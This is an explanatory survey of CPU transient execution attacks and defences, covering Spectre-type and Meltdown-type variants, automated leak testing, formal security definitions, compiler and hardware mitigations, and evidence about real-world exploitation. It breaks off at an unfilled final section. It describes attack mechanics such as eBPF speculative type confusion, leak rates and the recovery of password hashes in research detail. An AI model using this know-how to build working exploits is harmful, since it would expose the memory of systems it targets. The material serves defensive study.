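| Training Solo, ITS, 2025 | Intel Rocket Lake | 17 kilobytes | 0.24 seconds |
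| TONTOU, August 2026 | AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 bytes | 12 minutes 29 seconds |
| Branch Target Reuse, September 2026 | Recent Intel | 8 bytes | 8 minutes 32 seconds |

The 2026 attacks are far slower than those of 2024 and 2025, but this is not evidence that processors have become safer. The researchers used different chips, gadgets and numbers of cores, and they stopped optimising at different points. The times also exclude preparation, which took about 35 seconds for branch history injection and more than nine minutes for TONTOU. Accuracy differs too, and at 91.97%, about 330 of the 4,096 bytes would be wrong, so an attacker would have to read the page several times.

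A slow leak can still be serious if the attacker knows where to look. An attacker reading 8 bytes per second needs about 13 seconds to read a scrambled password of 100 characters. A user commented on Red Hat Bugzilla's *CVE-2026-64507 kernel* (2026) on 30 September that the Branch Target Reuse exploit was already public and could recover the administrator's scrambled password within minutes.

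## Surveys and automated tests that look for unknown variants

Case reports leave out the fixes that kept working, but surveys and automated tests are less selective. Some researchers have listed possible attacks and tried the untested ones. Others have run millions of random programs on real chips and looked for unexpected leaks. Both approaches found new attacks and gave researchers a way to test fixes that vendors had already released.

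### A classification tree with untested positions

Canella and colleagues arranged the known attacks in a tree by cause. The tree first separates Spectre-type from Meltdown-type attacks. It then divides Spectre-type attacks by the predictor they exploit and how the attacker trains it, and Meltdown-type attacks by the kind of fault. Attacks involving page faults are divided further by which permission bit in the page-table entry the transient instructions ignore.

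An attacker can train a branch predictor from inside the victim's process or from a separate process. In either case the training can use a branch at the same address as the victim's, or a branch elsewhere whose address happens to share the predictor entry. That makes four methods for each of three predictors:

| Predictor | Victim's process, same address | Victim's process, matching address | Other process, same address | Other process, matching address |
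|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional branches | Known | New | New | New |
| Branch target buffer (BTB) | New | Known | Known | Known |
| Return stack buffer (RSB) | Known | Known | Known | Known |

The researchers built working attacks for all four positions marked "new". On the Meltdown side, the tree has 14 positions, six of which already had attacks. Of the other eight, two leaked and six did not. Including the attack on stale reads, which needs no such training, the whole tree has 27 positions: 15 known attacks, six new ones and six negative results. These figures come from the final 2019 version of the paper, and earlier drafts have different counts.

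One new Meltdown-type attack bypassed protection keys, a feature of Intel server chips that lets a program lock parts of its own memory. Intel disputed that the other, the attack on bounds-checking instructions, was new. That attack also worked on AMD chips, where nobody had demonstrated a Meltdown-type attack before.

The new Spectre positions removed conditions that defenders had relied on. Earlier attacks on conditional branches trained the predictor by running the victim many times, so an enclave that is allowed to run only once seemed safe. Canella and colleagues showed that the attacker could do all the training outside the enclave. For the BTB, they found that a victim can mistrain its own indirect jumps by running them normally, and warned that this might get past mitigations that flush or divide the predictor before the victim starts. Branch history injection and Training Solo later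 confirmed that warning for isolated kernels.

The tree was less useful for causes it did not distinguish. It has no separate category for the shared branch history, for predictions at instructions that are not branches, or for the internal retries behind ZombieLoad. Those retries raise no exception, so they cannot be classified by exception type.

### Defences that failed on patched machines

Canella and colleagues next ran their attacks on fully patched systems. On three generations of Intel chips, transient instructions still got past both kinds of bounds-checking instruction and still overwrote read-only memory. The protection-key attack worked on a rented Amazon cloud server, and one bounds-checking attack worked on an AMD Ryzen Threadripper. All of these attacks stay within one privilege level. Vendors had protected the boundary between programs and the kernel but not the boundaries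 inside a program.

The makers of page-table isolation never designed it for boundaries inside a program, so it would be harsh to call that result a failure of the defense. The result for barrier instructions was worse, because they were an incomplete fix even when used as vendors recommended. The researchers placed a barrier after a bounds check and could still leak data on Intel and ARM chips. They used a single memory access and read the result from the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small store of recent address translations.

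Two alternatives withstood the tests. One was a newer ARM barrier combined with instructions that select a value without branching. The other was speculative load hardening (SLH), in which the compiler makes the address of each read depend on the preceding checks, so that a read on a mispredicted path gets a harmless address. The researchers cautioned that their experiment might have failed to bypass SLH. Randal recounts that Patrignani and Guarnieri did find leaks in the original version in 2021 and proposed a stronger one. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023 that the original did not stop leaks through arithmetic instructions whose running time depends on their inputs, and proposed a third version.

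One hardware fix also passed. Intel described Whiskey Lake as immune to the original Meltdown, and the attack leaked nothing there even with page-table isolation switched off.

### How many combinations work?

Randal concludes more broadly from such results that attackers can pair many triggers with many channels, while each common mitigation covers a small part of those combinations. Barriers don't stop leaks through the TLB, the instruction cache or the circuits for vector arithmetic. SLH applies only to conditional branches. A control called STIBP stops one thread from training the predictions of another thread on the same core, but has no effect within a process. Another control, SSBD, prevents stale reads by making reads wait for earlier writes, but it doesn't stop any other Spectre variant.

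Seven triggers and thirteen channels make 91 pairs. Randal acknowledges that not every known side channel has a paper demonstrating it in a Spectre attack, but the survey's examples give a rough count of the pairs shown to work. Five works appear under both a trigger and a channel, and together they account for seven pairs. NetSpectre, for instance, used a conditional branch to start the speculation and the timing of vector instructions to get the data out. SMoTherSpectre poisoned the BTB and measured competition for the processor's execution circuits.

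Seven is a minimum, because the lists contain only highlights. Three of the thirteen channels are levels of the ordinary data cache, and Randal reports that most attacks that work through the largest level also work through the other two. If all seven triggers work through all three levels, they form 21 working pairs. Each of the other ten channels has at least one example in the survey, which brings the total to 31, or about a third of 91. The remaining pairs may work or fail, or researchers may not have been interested enough to try them.

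It would therefore be wrong to speak of 91 known attacks, but the argument holds with fewer. A defender who closes one channel has to be sure that the attacker can't use another, and in the barrier test the attacker did use another. Randal concludes that preventing transient access to the secret is more tractable than closing every channel through which it might leak.

The survey is less useful for judging practical risk, because it counts a mitigation as inadequate if any variant gets past it. Canella and colleagues broke several mitigations themselves but still thought the default ones were probably sufficient for most users.

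### Speculative type confusion

Attackers can also evade a fix without changing the predictor or the channel if the fix relies on finding one code pattern. Linux developers protected the kernel against the bounds-check attack by marking individual array accesses. Canella and colleagues report that in April 2018 the developers' search tool listed 736 candidates, when the kernel had about 15 protected accesses. They also found 13 places where developers had later removed the protection.

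Kirzner and Morrison (2021), in *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, looked for attacks through conditional branches that involve no bounds check. In speculative type confusion, a wrong prediction makes the program treat a value of one type as another. For example, the program may use a number supplied by the attacker as a memory address.

Their main example uses eBPF, the facility for loading small programs into the Linux kernel. The kernel checks each program before accepting it. Suppose a program does the following:

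1. It starts with a valid address in register 6 and a number chosen by the attacker in register 9.
2. If a stored value is 0, it copies the number from register 9 into register 6.
3. If the stored value is 1, it reads memory at the address in register 6.

The value cannot be both 0 and 1, so a correct run never executes both steps 2 and 3. The kernel's checker applies the same logic and accepts the program. It adds no Spectre protection because it has verified that the address in step 3 is valid and within bounds. But if the processor mispredicts both conditions, it copies the attacker's number and then reads memory using that number as the address.

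No valid input takes both paths, so valid inputs could not train the predictor to do so. Kirzner and Morrison instead trained it from their own process, using a copy of the two branches in which both conditions could hold. This was one of the training methods that Canella and colleagues had added to the tree. Kirzner and Morrison tried every position in a two-megabyte buffer to find one where the copy shared predictor entries with the kernel's version. The search succeeded in 46 of 50 experiments, and successful searches took 9.5 minutes on average. The attack then read kernel memory at 6.7 kilobytes per second with 99% accuracy, or at 735 bytes per second without errors.

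The attack exploits the same mispredicted conditional branches as the original Spectre example. It bypassed the kernel's protection even though the protection still worked as intended at every bounds check.

Withdrawing eBPF from ordinary users closes this route, but the researchers found that compilers can create the same problem by accident. A compiler may reuse a register for an untrusted value because it can prove that a later read of that register won't happen on the same path. GCC, Clang and the Microsoft and Intel compilers all produced vulnerable code from an innocent-looking test function. Microsoft's recommended Spectre setting and Intel's lightweight one didn't protect it, but the two companies' heavier settings did, as did SLH in Clang. GCC offered only a tool that programmers apply to one variable at a time, and a programmer who associates Spectre with bounds checks would have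 no reason to apply it here.

An earlier fix, retpoline, led to part of the problem. It slowed indirect calls, so Linux developers replaced some of them with a series of conditional branches that pick the right function. A misprediction in these branches can send an object to a function meant for another type. Kirzner and Morrison found dozens of places where this was dangerous but not exploitable, often by luck. In some, the attacker controls only 32 bits of a variable, too few to form a kernel address on a 64-bit machine. If a later version of Linux widened that variable, the code would become exploitable and no one would have reason to notice.

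### Random programs on real chips

Model-based relational testing depends much less on people knowing what to look for than all the work described so far. It generates random programs, runs them on a real processor, and compares the leaks with those that a simple model of the processor allows. Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025), in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, extended the open-source tool Revizor to test the boundaries between virtual machines, the kernel and ordinary programs.

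A test proceeds as follows:

1. The tool writes a random program, with one part for a victim and one for an attacker, and 50 random sets of starting data.
2. The model runs the program and records what the attacker may learn, which here means the addresses the victim uses and the path it takes through its code.
3. The real processor runs the same program, and the tool records which parts of the cache it touched while the attacker was measuring.
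4. The tool looks for two runs that give the attacker the same data and are identical according to the model, but leave different traces in the real cache.

Suppose the victim stores the number 3 in one run and 9 in another, at the same address. The model predicts identical cache traces. If the traces differ, the stored number has leaked. The tester doesn't have to guess in advance which buffer or predictor is responsible.

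The comparison is noisy because switching between virtual machines runs microcode that the researchers couldn't inspect, and two identical runs may leave different traces. The researchers therefore repeated each run and used Pearson's chi-squared test to compare how often each trace occurred. The test adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all the traces, where the expected count is a trace's average count across the two sets of runs.

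For example, suppose a trace appears in 14 of 15 runs with one secret and in 2 of 15 with the other. The expected count is 8 for that trace and 7 for its absence, so the result is 36/8 + 36/7, or about 9.6. If the trace had appeared in 8 runs with one secret and 7 with the other, the result would be about 0.07, which chance easily explains. When a difference exceeded the threshold, the tool repeated the comparison with 40, 160 and then 320 runs, and reported only differences that persisted.

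The researchers tested three Intel and three AMD chips in 304 campaigns, which took 88 machine-days and covered almost 30 million programs. The tool found all six known kinds of leak that the set-up could expose, including Meltdown, Foreshadow and MDS. It also found four new ones and raised only two false alarms.

They then used it to test fixes. Intel's recommended methods of clearing buffers and flushing the L1 cache both stopped the MDS leaks. A similar-looking instruction that writes back and empties the caches did not stop them, but Intel had never recommended it. They also tried three versions of page-table isolation on chips with the Meltdown flaw. Marking the kernel's pages as absent did not stop the leak. Removing their entries stopped Meltdown but still let MDS leaks through. Removing the entries and clearing the buffers left no leak that the tool could find. A few automated runs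 reproduced a sequence of discoveries that the industry made between January 2018 and May 2019.

The tool also detected a faulty fix that had nearly gone into Linux. The draft patch was meant to clear leftover data from the processor's division circuit by performing a harmless division, but it did this in the code that handles exceptions instead of just before the kernel hands over to a program. Reviewers had noticed the mistake in time, and the tool found it without any information about where to look.

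### The Transient Scheduler Attacks

Two of the four new leaks were serious, and both appeared on an AMD Zen 4 chip. In one, a virtual machine could read another's data one bit at a time if the data was in the cache. The attacker reads from an address that matches the victim's virtual address but maps to different physical memory. The victim's cached value then affects the timing of later instructions. The other leak let an ordinary program recover any of roughly the last 32 values written before the measurement, including values written by the kernel.

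In June 2024, Oleksenko and colleagues reported the leaks their tool had exposed, but they did not know the cause. AMD investigated, worked out the mechanism, and on 8 July 2025 published a bulletin on what it called Transient Scheduler Attacks. Accounts of who found them differ slightly. According to The Hacker News' *AMD Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025), AMD said the issues came to light in the Microsoft and ETH Zurich study. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* credits AMD with discovering the attacks while it investigated the study. The CVE numbers that Oleksenko and colleagues give for their two serious leaks are the ones that Supermicro lists as medium severity, which directly links the study to the attacks.

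That further work mattered because the researchers had not tested any Zen 3 chips, yet Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-7029* lists both Zen 3 and Zen 4 server processors as affected. AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) calls for new microcode together with updates to operating systems and virtual machine software.

The other two leaks exposed system registers that hold little of value, such as a number identifying the processor. AMD does not plan to fix these leaks, but they contradict an AMD white paper that had said the company's chips were not vulnerable to leaks of this kind. On Zen 1, the tool also reported a violation that AMD could not reproduce on equivalent hardware and that the researchers did not explain.

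### Spectre on RISC-V chips

Researchers can also try known attacks on hardware that nobody has examined. RISC-V is an open instruction set, which any company may use to design processors. *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026), which researchers from the German security institute CISPA and KU Leuven presented in August, tested whether Spectre works on the out-of-order RISC-V models then on sale, the SiFive P550 and T-Head's Xuantie C910 and C920. Many people had assumed that commercial RISC-V chips were too simple for Spectre, and researchers had mostly studied open-source academic designs instead.

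*Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (SC Media, 2026) reports that the chips were open to all four main types of Spectre attack, which exploit conditional branches, the BTB, the RSB and stale reads. On the C910, the researchers read arbitrary kernel memory at 338 bytes per second. At that rate, a 4,096-byte page takes about 12 seconds.

Compilers, operating systems and applications for RISC-V had almost no Spectre protection for these attacks to bypass. The instruction set has no dedicated barrier against speculation. The researchers measured which existing instructions happen to stop speculation on today's chips, and they call using these instructions a stopgap. They also searched the Linux kernel for gadgets and submitted patches, and the kernel's developers accepted several of them.

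More than eight years after the first disclosure, chip makers were still selling new designs with the original weakness. Each protection described so far was specific to a particular chip, compiler or kernel, so a company starting on another instruction set adopted the same optimisations without the protections.

### Counts and negative results

The number of variants depends heavily on how they are counted. Canella and colleagues give the Foreshadow attacks on enclaves, operating systems and virtual machines a single position in their classification tree, and they don't treat NetSpectre as a separate variant because it applies a known attack over a network. Speculative type confusion through conditional branches adds no new position, because the tree already has one for that predictor. Yet it defeated fixes that had stopped the earlier attack. A count by cause can therefore miss an attack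 that defeats existing fixes, which is what matters to a defender, while a count of published names counts some causes more than once.

Vendors have their own reasons to count few findings as new vulnerabilities. In August 2026 a researcher reported a tool called SymSpec, which is better at detecting gadgets. AMD's *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution* (2026) replied that the work described no new vulnerability and that existing guidance still applied, though it listed every Zen processor as affected. That classification is reasonable, but it is of little help to someone whose software contains a gadget that older tools missed.

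The number of attacks found also rises when more people look for them, so a year with many new attacks may reflect more searching rather than worse chips. In *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks*, Schneier (2018) recalled predicting in January 2018 that more such flaws would follow, because security researchers were only starting to examine processors closely.

Negative results need at least as much care. Canella and colleagues found no leak after alignment faults and suspected that the processor raised these faults too early for data to leak. Van Schaik and colleagues later used the same kind of fault to leak data that happened to be in a buffer, whereas the earlier test had looked for the data at the requested address.

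The random testing campaigns by Oleksenko and colleagues did not cover the training of branch predictors across boundaries, so they could not have found most of the attacks on retpoline or eIBRS. They also left out shared memory and self-modifying code. Even within its range, the tool can miss leaks. When the researchers repeated each successful search ten times with different random programs, it found 98% of the violations within four hours, but 4% of the repeat searches found nothing. These searches were for leaks the tool had already caught once, so its miss rate for leaks it has never caught, which is unknown, is probably higher.

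## Formal models and processor designs that address the whole class

Testing can find leaks, but it cannot prove that a program or chip has none. Researchers need a definition of safety that does not depend on particular attacks, and a proof that a fix meets it, to show that the fix also stops undiscovered attacks. Several teams have written such definitions and proved that some defences satisfy them. But the proofs apply only to simplified models of processors, and real processors have leaked in ways those models do not include.

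### Speculative non-interference

Cryptographers already had a rule, called constant-time programming, for code that handles secrets. The code must not branch on a secret, use one to choose a memory address, or give one to an instruction whose running time depends on its inputs. An observer who sees the program's path and the addresses it uses then learns nothing secret. But the rule covers only the instructions the program calls for, so code can obey it and still leak secrets through transient execution.

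Fabian, Guarnieri and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics*, set out a further requirement, speculative non-interference. Take two starting states, σ and σ′, that agree on all public data but may differ in their secrets. N(σ) is everything the observer sees when the program runs from σ without speculation, and S(σ) is everything the observer sees when it runs with speculation. The program is safe if, for every such pair:

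```
if N(σ) = N(σ′), then S(σ) = S(σ′)
```

In words, two runs that look alike without speculation must also look alike with it.

The bounds-check example from Kocher and colleagues fails this test. Suppose the attacker sends `x = 2000`, and the byte at that position is 75 in one run and 84 in the other.

| | Secret byte is 75 | Secret byte is 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Without speculation | Reads `array1_size`, skips the second line | Same |
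| Extra steps with speculation | Reads position 2,000 of `array1`, then position 307,200 of `array2` | Reads position 2,000 of `array1`, then position 344,064 of `array2` |

The test does not depend on how the attacker trained the predictor or which side channel revealed the address, so it also covers undiscovered ways to train the predictor or reveal the address. This program would pass if it had a barrier after the bounds check.

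The requirement covers only the leaks that speculation adds. A program that branches on a password can meet it, because runs with different passwords already differ without speculation. Developers who want to keep the password secret must also follow the constant-time rule.

Manufacturers rarely publish how their predictors work, so Fabian and colleagues assume the worst case. Their model follows the wrong direction at every branch for a limited number of instructions, then takes the right one. With nested branches, a wrong guess at the inner branch could use up the outer branch's limit before the program reaches the leak, so instructions on the inner wrong path do not count toward that limit. For each kind of speculation they modelled, they proved that a program that is safe under this worst-case assumption is safe with any predictor.

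### Contracts between hardware and software

A proof about a program is useful only if the real chip reveals no more than the chip in the model. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) turned this condition into a requirement for chip designers. A hardware-software contract lists what a chip may reveal as it runs each instruction. A chip satisfies the contract if an attacker can never distinguish two runs of a program that reveal the same information under the contract. On such a chip, a program's secrets are safe from that attacker if the program keeps them out of the information the contract allows the chip to reveal.

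*Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives an example that doesn't involve speculative execution. A simple chip takes one cycle to do a division if the divisor is 0 or 1, and 32 cycles otherwise. The attacker can see when each instruction finishes.

- **Contract A** lets a division reveal its divisor. The chip satisfies it, because the timing depends on nothing else.
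- **Contract B** lets a division reveal only the number being divided. The chip violates it. If that number is 0 in both runs, the permitted observations are identical, but with a divisor of 0 the division takes one cycle and with a divisor of 42 it takes 32.

A contract also restricts later designs. If an engineer added a shortcut for dividing the number 0, every program would still compute correct results, but the chip would no longer satisfy contract A.

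The strictest useful contract for speculation lets a chip reveal only the path and memory addresses of the correct run. Chips open to Spectre violate it, as the bounds-check table shows. A looser contract also lets a chip reveal the path and addresses of mispredicted runs. Guarnieri and colleagues proved that their model of a speculative processor meets this looser contract with no protection. A chip can therefore satisfy the looser contract and still leave programmers to prevent every speculative leak themselves.

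### Can software do it alone?

Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019), in *Spectre is here to stay*, argued that it cannot, at least for code that shares a process. They worked at Google and had spent months attacking and defending V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nearly every processor optimisation that depends on hidden state, not only the cache, can serve as a timing side channel.
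2. A coarse clock does not prevent this. On a 3 GHz processor, a read that misses the fastest cache might take 9 cycles longer, or 3 nanoseconds, while the clock that a programming language offers might tick every 1,000 nanoseconds. If the attacker repeats the operation 334 times, the difference exceeds one tick.
3. Speculation lets a program run past the checks that its language inserts. An attacker can use this to build a "universal read gadget", a procedure that obeys every rule of the language and can still read any bit of its process's memory.
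4. No known software measure stops every variant. Barriers protect only the paths that contain them, and an attacker who poisons the branch target buffer (BTB) can jump past them. To deal with stale reads, a compiler would have to assume that any recent write to memory might not have taken effect yet.

The third step has good evidence, because the researchers built working gadgets in JavaScript and WebAssembly, another language for web pages. The second step is more of an argument than a proof. They reason that nearly every optimisation can be repeated, since one that stopped working after a while would save only a fixed amount of time. This is convincing for caches and predictors, but the attacker also needs the secret to stay in place during the repetitions. A malicious web page can usually count on that, though not if the victim uses a key once and then erases it.

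The fourth step is partly about how much each defence slows programs. Developers could in principle put a barrier before every read. In V8, barriers at every branch alone made the Octane benchmark take 2.8 times as long, and retpoline made it take 1.52 times as long. Masks, which force an out-of-range index to a harmless value, slowed it by 10%, and a broader version slowed it by 19%. V8's engineers also doubted that Intel's barrier stops all speculation, since Intel had not published how it works. Canella and colleagues supported that doubt by leaking data past barriers. Masks were also fragile, and a V8 engineer once added an optimisation that accidentally removed them.

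The case is stronger for stale reads. Davoli, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *dfence*, agree that software cannot detect this kind of misprediction. However, software can turn on SSBD, the hardware control against stale reads, so the argument rules out software alone but not software with hardware support.

Chrome's developers moved to site isolation, which puts pages from different websites into separate processes. Mcilroy and colleagues studied only attacks within a process, so their work does not show that the boundary between processes is safe. Later attacks on processes and kernels show that this boundary has needed repairs too.

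### Speculative Load Hardening and its revisions

V8's broader mask resembles Speculative Load Hardening (SLH), the compiler defence that Canella and colleagues could not bypass. The LLVM compiler, where SLH originated, reserves a register for a mask that is all zeros on the correct path and all ones after a misprediction. The program updates the mask with conditional-move instructions, which the processor does not predict, and combines each value it reads with the mask using a bitwise OR. In the bounds-check example, this turns the secret 75, or any other byte, into 255, so the attacker always sees page 255.

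This works for secrets that the program reads only on a wrong path. Guarnieri and colleagues give a variant in which the program reads the secret before the check:

```
x = A[y];
if (y < size_A)
    temp &= B[x * 64];
```

The read of `A[y]` is not transient, so the mask leaves `x` unchanged. If the processor then mispredicts the check, it uses `x` to choose an address in `B` and the secret leaks. The original version of SLH masked the results of reads but not the addresses given to them. Patrignani and Guarnieri (*Exorcising Spectres with Secure Compilers*, 2019) proved that this version therefore violates speculative non-interference, though it satisfies a weaker property that protects data read only transiently. Their stronger version also masks the addresses.

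*Do You Even Lift?* (2024) explains that the attacker in the earlier proof could not observe how long an instruction takes. The proof is therefore consistent with the timing leaks that Zhang and colleagues later found and closed in an extended version. Both leaks were sidesteps, because they exploited the same mispredicted branches through operations that SLH had left unmasked.

The added protection makes programs much slower. Davoli and colleagues put the average overhead of the extended version at about 150% on SPEC2017, a standard set of test programs, when it protects every branch. Barriers at every branch add 300%. A job that normally takes 100 seconds would take 250 seconds with the masks and 400 with the barriers.

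Developers can reduce the slowdown from speculative load hardening (SLH) by masking fewer values. *FSLH* (2025) treats SLH as a family of defences that track mispredictions in the same way but mask different operations. In selective versions, a programmer or compiler masks only the values that could leak secrets, which requires a reliable way to identify those values.

The analysis tool Spectector, which Fabian and colleagues developed, confirmed that SLH makes the standard bounds-check program safe. That result is correct, but it applies only to that program, and the original SLH failed on others.

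### Designs that restrict speculation in the processor

Hardware can do more than a compiler because the processor tracks which of its predictions are still unconfirmed. In the bounds-check example, a design that delays all speculative loads would hold back the read of the secret until `array1_size` had arrived and the processor had completed the check.

Taint tracking delays less work. The processor reads the secret early but marks it, and everything computed from it, as tainted. In Speculative Taint Tracking (STT), the processor can multiply 75 by 4,096 but cannot use the result to request a position in `array2` until it has confirmed the branch. A related design, Non-speculative Data Access (NDA), also delays the multiplication until then.

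Other designs let both reads proceed but hide or undo their effect on the cache. An attacker might still use a channel other than the cache. Guarnieri and colleagues list several of these designs but prove no guarantees for them.

| Approach | What can still leak | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier at every branch | Stale reads, jumps past the barrier, and address translations on some chips | 2.8 times the running time on Octane, 4 times on SPEC2017 |
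| Extended SLH | Anything that does not start with a conditional branch | 2.5 times the running time on SPEC2017 |
| Hiding cache changes | Secrets sent through other channels | Changes to the cache system |
| Taint tracking (STT, NDA) | Secrets the program had already read properly | Often extensive hardware changes |
| Delaying all speculative loads | Secrets that decide a branch on a mispredicted path | Generally slower than taint tracking |
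| No speculation | Only what the program reveals anyway | Loses the speed gained from prediction |

A processor that delays all speculative loads can still leak a secret. Suppose a program has properly read a secret bit into a register. The processor then mispredicts a branch and, on the wrong path, reaches a second branch that depends on the bit. It can choose which instructions to fetch next without loading any data, and the fetched instructions leave a trace in the instruction cache.

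Guarnieri and colleagues proved that taint tracking and delayed loads both protect data that a program reads only transiently. This suits browsers, where untrusted code has no legitimate access to the secret. With either defense, bounds checks are enough to protect it, without extra barriers. Cryptographic code has to read its own keys, so it still needs protection in software. Taint tracking could therefore reasonably count as a fix for the whole class of mispredicted-branch attacks in browsers, but not in encryption libraries.

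Of these approaches, only a processor without speculation met the strictest contract in the analysis. The proofs hold for any cache and any branch predictor that fits the model, even if the attacker sees nearly all of the processor's internal state apart from the data values. But the modelled processor speculates only on conditional branches, so the proofs do not cover poisoned returns, stale reads, or the buffer leaks of the MDS attacks.

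### Proofs and protection in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made speculative leaks easier to check for and prevent. In *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style*, Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2026) reuse older constant-time tools by rewriting the program so that the attacker's control over the branch predictor becomes an ordinary input, a list of true and false values. At each branch, the rewritten program follows the next value on the list instead of its own condition.

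In one example, a program stores a secret at position 5 of an array. A loop then overwrites positions 0 to 9 with public data, and the program uses the value at position 5 as an address. In a correct run, that value is always public. But if the processor predicts that the loop ends immediately, position 5 still contains the secret. The rewritten program skips the loop in ordinary execution when given a list that starts with "false", so a tool that doesn't model speculation can find the leak.

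The researchers proved that a program is safe under speculation exactly when its rewritten version is constant-time. Within their model, the method therefore neither misses leaks nor reports false ones, although the tool that checks the rewritten program can have its own limits. Their main result covers mispredicted conditional branches, and they also show how to extend the method to stale reads.

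Davoli and colleagues propose a new processor instruction, `dfence`, which makes the processor withhold one register's value from later instructions until the value no longer depends on an unconfirmed prediction. Instructions that do not need the value can continue, whereas an ordinary barrier delays every instruction after it. In the bounds-check example, the programmer would place `dfence` between the two reads. Because the processor tracks its own predictions, `dfence` also works for stale reads, which SLH cannot handle.

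A missing `dfence` would still leave a leak, so the researchers wrote a checker for Jasmin, a language for cryptographic code. The checker gives every value two labels, one for correct execution and one for speculative execution. When a value is read from memory, its speculative label becomes "secret", because a transient read might have fetched anything. A `dfence` resets that label to match the other one. The checker rejects a program that uses a value as an address unless both of the value's labels are "public".

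On Proteus, a research processor, `dfence` slowed the team's cryptographic benchmarks by less than 1% on average. In the same tests, SLH alone slowed them by up to 9%, and SSBD by up to 56%. The 1% is not comparable with the 150% for extended SLH, which was measured on general programs with every branch protected.

The proof for `dfence` assumes that other measures protect returns and indirect jumps, so the instruction is not meant to stop an attack like Inception. The proof also excludes leaks through power use, changes in clock frequency, and prefetchers that act on the contents of memory.

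### Leaks outside the model

Mcilroy and colleagues sketched a proof for their masks in 2019, but such proofs can be narrow. Theirs assumes that memory address 0, where masked reads go, contains no secret and that the processor speculates only on conditional branches. The same paper describes attacks through indirect jumps and stale reads that defeat the masks.

Modelling each kind of speculation separately can miss leaks that depend on two kinds at once. Fabian and colleagues give an example in which a program changes a pointer to a secret so that it points to public data. The program leaks the secret only if the processor mispredicts a branch and also reads the old pointer before the change takes effect, so a tool that checks for either misprediction alone finds nothing. The researchers therefore developed a way to combine models, and built 18 combinations from five kinds of speculation.

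Even a combined model can include only known mechanisms. Fabian and colleagues cite Oleksenko and colleagues' discovery that some Intel processors speculate on division. When the processor divides a 128-bit number, it may begin by assuming that the upper half is zero. Models that covered only branches and memory accesses did not capture this behaviour, but once it was known, Fabian and colleagues could describe it in their framework.

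Ruling out such surprises would require verifying the actual chip design against a contract, which so far has worked mainly for small, open designs. According to Reineke, the method in *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) verified a small research core and a simple out-of-order processor. Another method handled a more complex open design, but it established only which instructions can safely receive secrets, and it excluded branches and memory accesses even when they used only public data.

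Commercial designs are secret, and Reineke thinks they are probably too complex for their own makers to verify with current methods. Intel and Arm guarantee that the timing of certain instructions will not depend on the data they process if software turns on a special mode. These guarantees do not rule out timing differences caused by speculation, and Reineke considers it an open question how to state the guarantees precisely as contracts.

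## Deployed systems: what the fixes cost and whether anyone was attacked

Nobody can yet prove a commercial processor safe, so the machines in use depend mostly on instance fixes. Relying on them is arguably reasonable, because an attacker who wants a company's passwords can usually get them more easily through ordinary software flaws, like the ones Stone counted. A fix only has to make transient execution attacks harder than those alternatives. Such a fix also slows down only the affected chips, and operating systems can drop it once a new chip repairs the flaw. Some doubted that most users needed even these fixes. The Record's *First Fully Weaponized Spectre Exploit Discovered Online* quotes a March 2018 post by Martijn Grooten, who thought that for most people and organisations "the cure was going to be worse than the disease".

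This argument is only as good as two factual claims, that attackers are not using these leaks and that the fixes are cheap.

### Attack code in malware collections

On the website *Meltdown and Spectre*, the discoverers of the two original attacks answered "We don't know" when asked whether anyone had abused the flaws in real attacks.

Soon after the disclosure, experts at AV-TEST, Fortinet and Minerva Labs saw a spike in files related to both flaws uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. According to The Record, as quoted by Slashdot, the files turned out to be harmless variations of the researchers' own demonstration code.

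A more serious file, a working Spectre exploit for Linux, appeared in February 2021, uploaded along with a Windows version. Voisin (2021) analysed the Linux exploit in *Spectre exploits in the "wild"*. On a vulnerable Fedora machine, it read the file of scrambled passwords in a couple of minutes. It started a login attempt in the background to make the system load the password file into memory, then followed the kernel's records to find it there. No antivirus program on VirusTotal flagged the exploit before Voisin wrote about it.

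The Record found no evidence that anyone had used this code in an attack. It linked the code to CANVAS, a toolkit for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. One of these testers may have uploaded the code.

The exploit is also some evidence in favour of instance fixes. It probably relied on a gadget that Linux developers had repaired in 2018. It also aborted on machines with SMAP, a processor feature that keeps the kernel from touching ordinary programs' memory except where the kernel explicitly allows it. Andrew Cooper of Citrix told Voisin that the exploit presumably passed the secret through the attacker's own memory, which SMAP blocks. A more sophisticated attacker could get around this by using kernel memory instead.

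### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

A transient execution attack only reads memory and times its own accesses, whereas an ordinary break-in may change a file or add an entry to a log. The discoverers of these attacks warned that they leave no trace in traditional logs and are hard to tell apart from normal programs. Antivirus software can recognise a particular attack program only after somebody has identified it. A stolen password works like any other, so a victim who notices a later break-in may never learn how the attacker got the password.

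The lack of reported attacks is decent evidence against mass use by criminals but poor evidence against rare use on selected targets. Its strength depends on the chance, d, that somebody detects and reports any given attack, and nobody knows d. If attacks are independent, the chance that all of n attacks stay unknown is (1 − d)^n. For 50 attacks, that is 0.5% if d is 10% but 61% if d is 1%. For 1,000 attacks, it is about 1 in 23,000 even if d is 1%.

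Technical difficulty alone does not explain it. At WHY2025, a hacker camp in the Netherlands, researchers presented L1TF Reloaded, which combines Foreshadow with "half-Spectre", a transient read that brings a secret into the cache without sending it anywhere. The combination bypassed commonly deployed software mitigations. On a real public cloud, the researchers stole a web server's private key from another virtual machine without interacting with the victim or knowing the host in detail. Google Cloud paid them $151,515, its highest bounty at the time.

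### What the default protections cost

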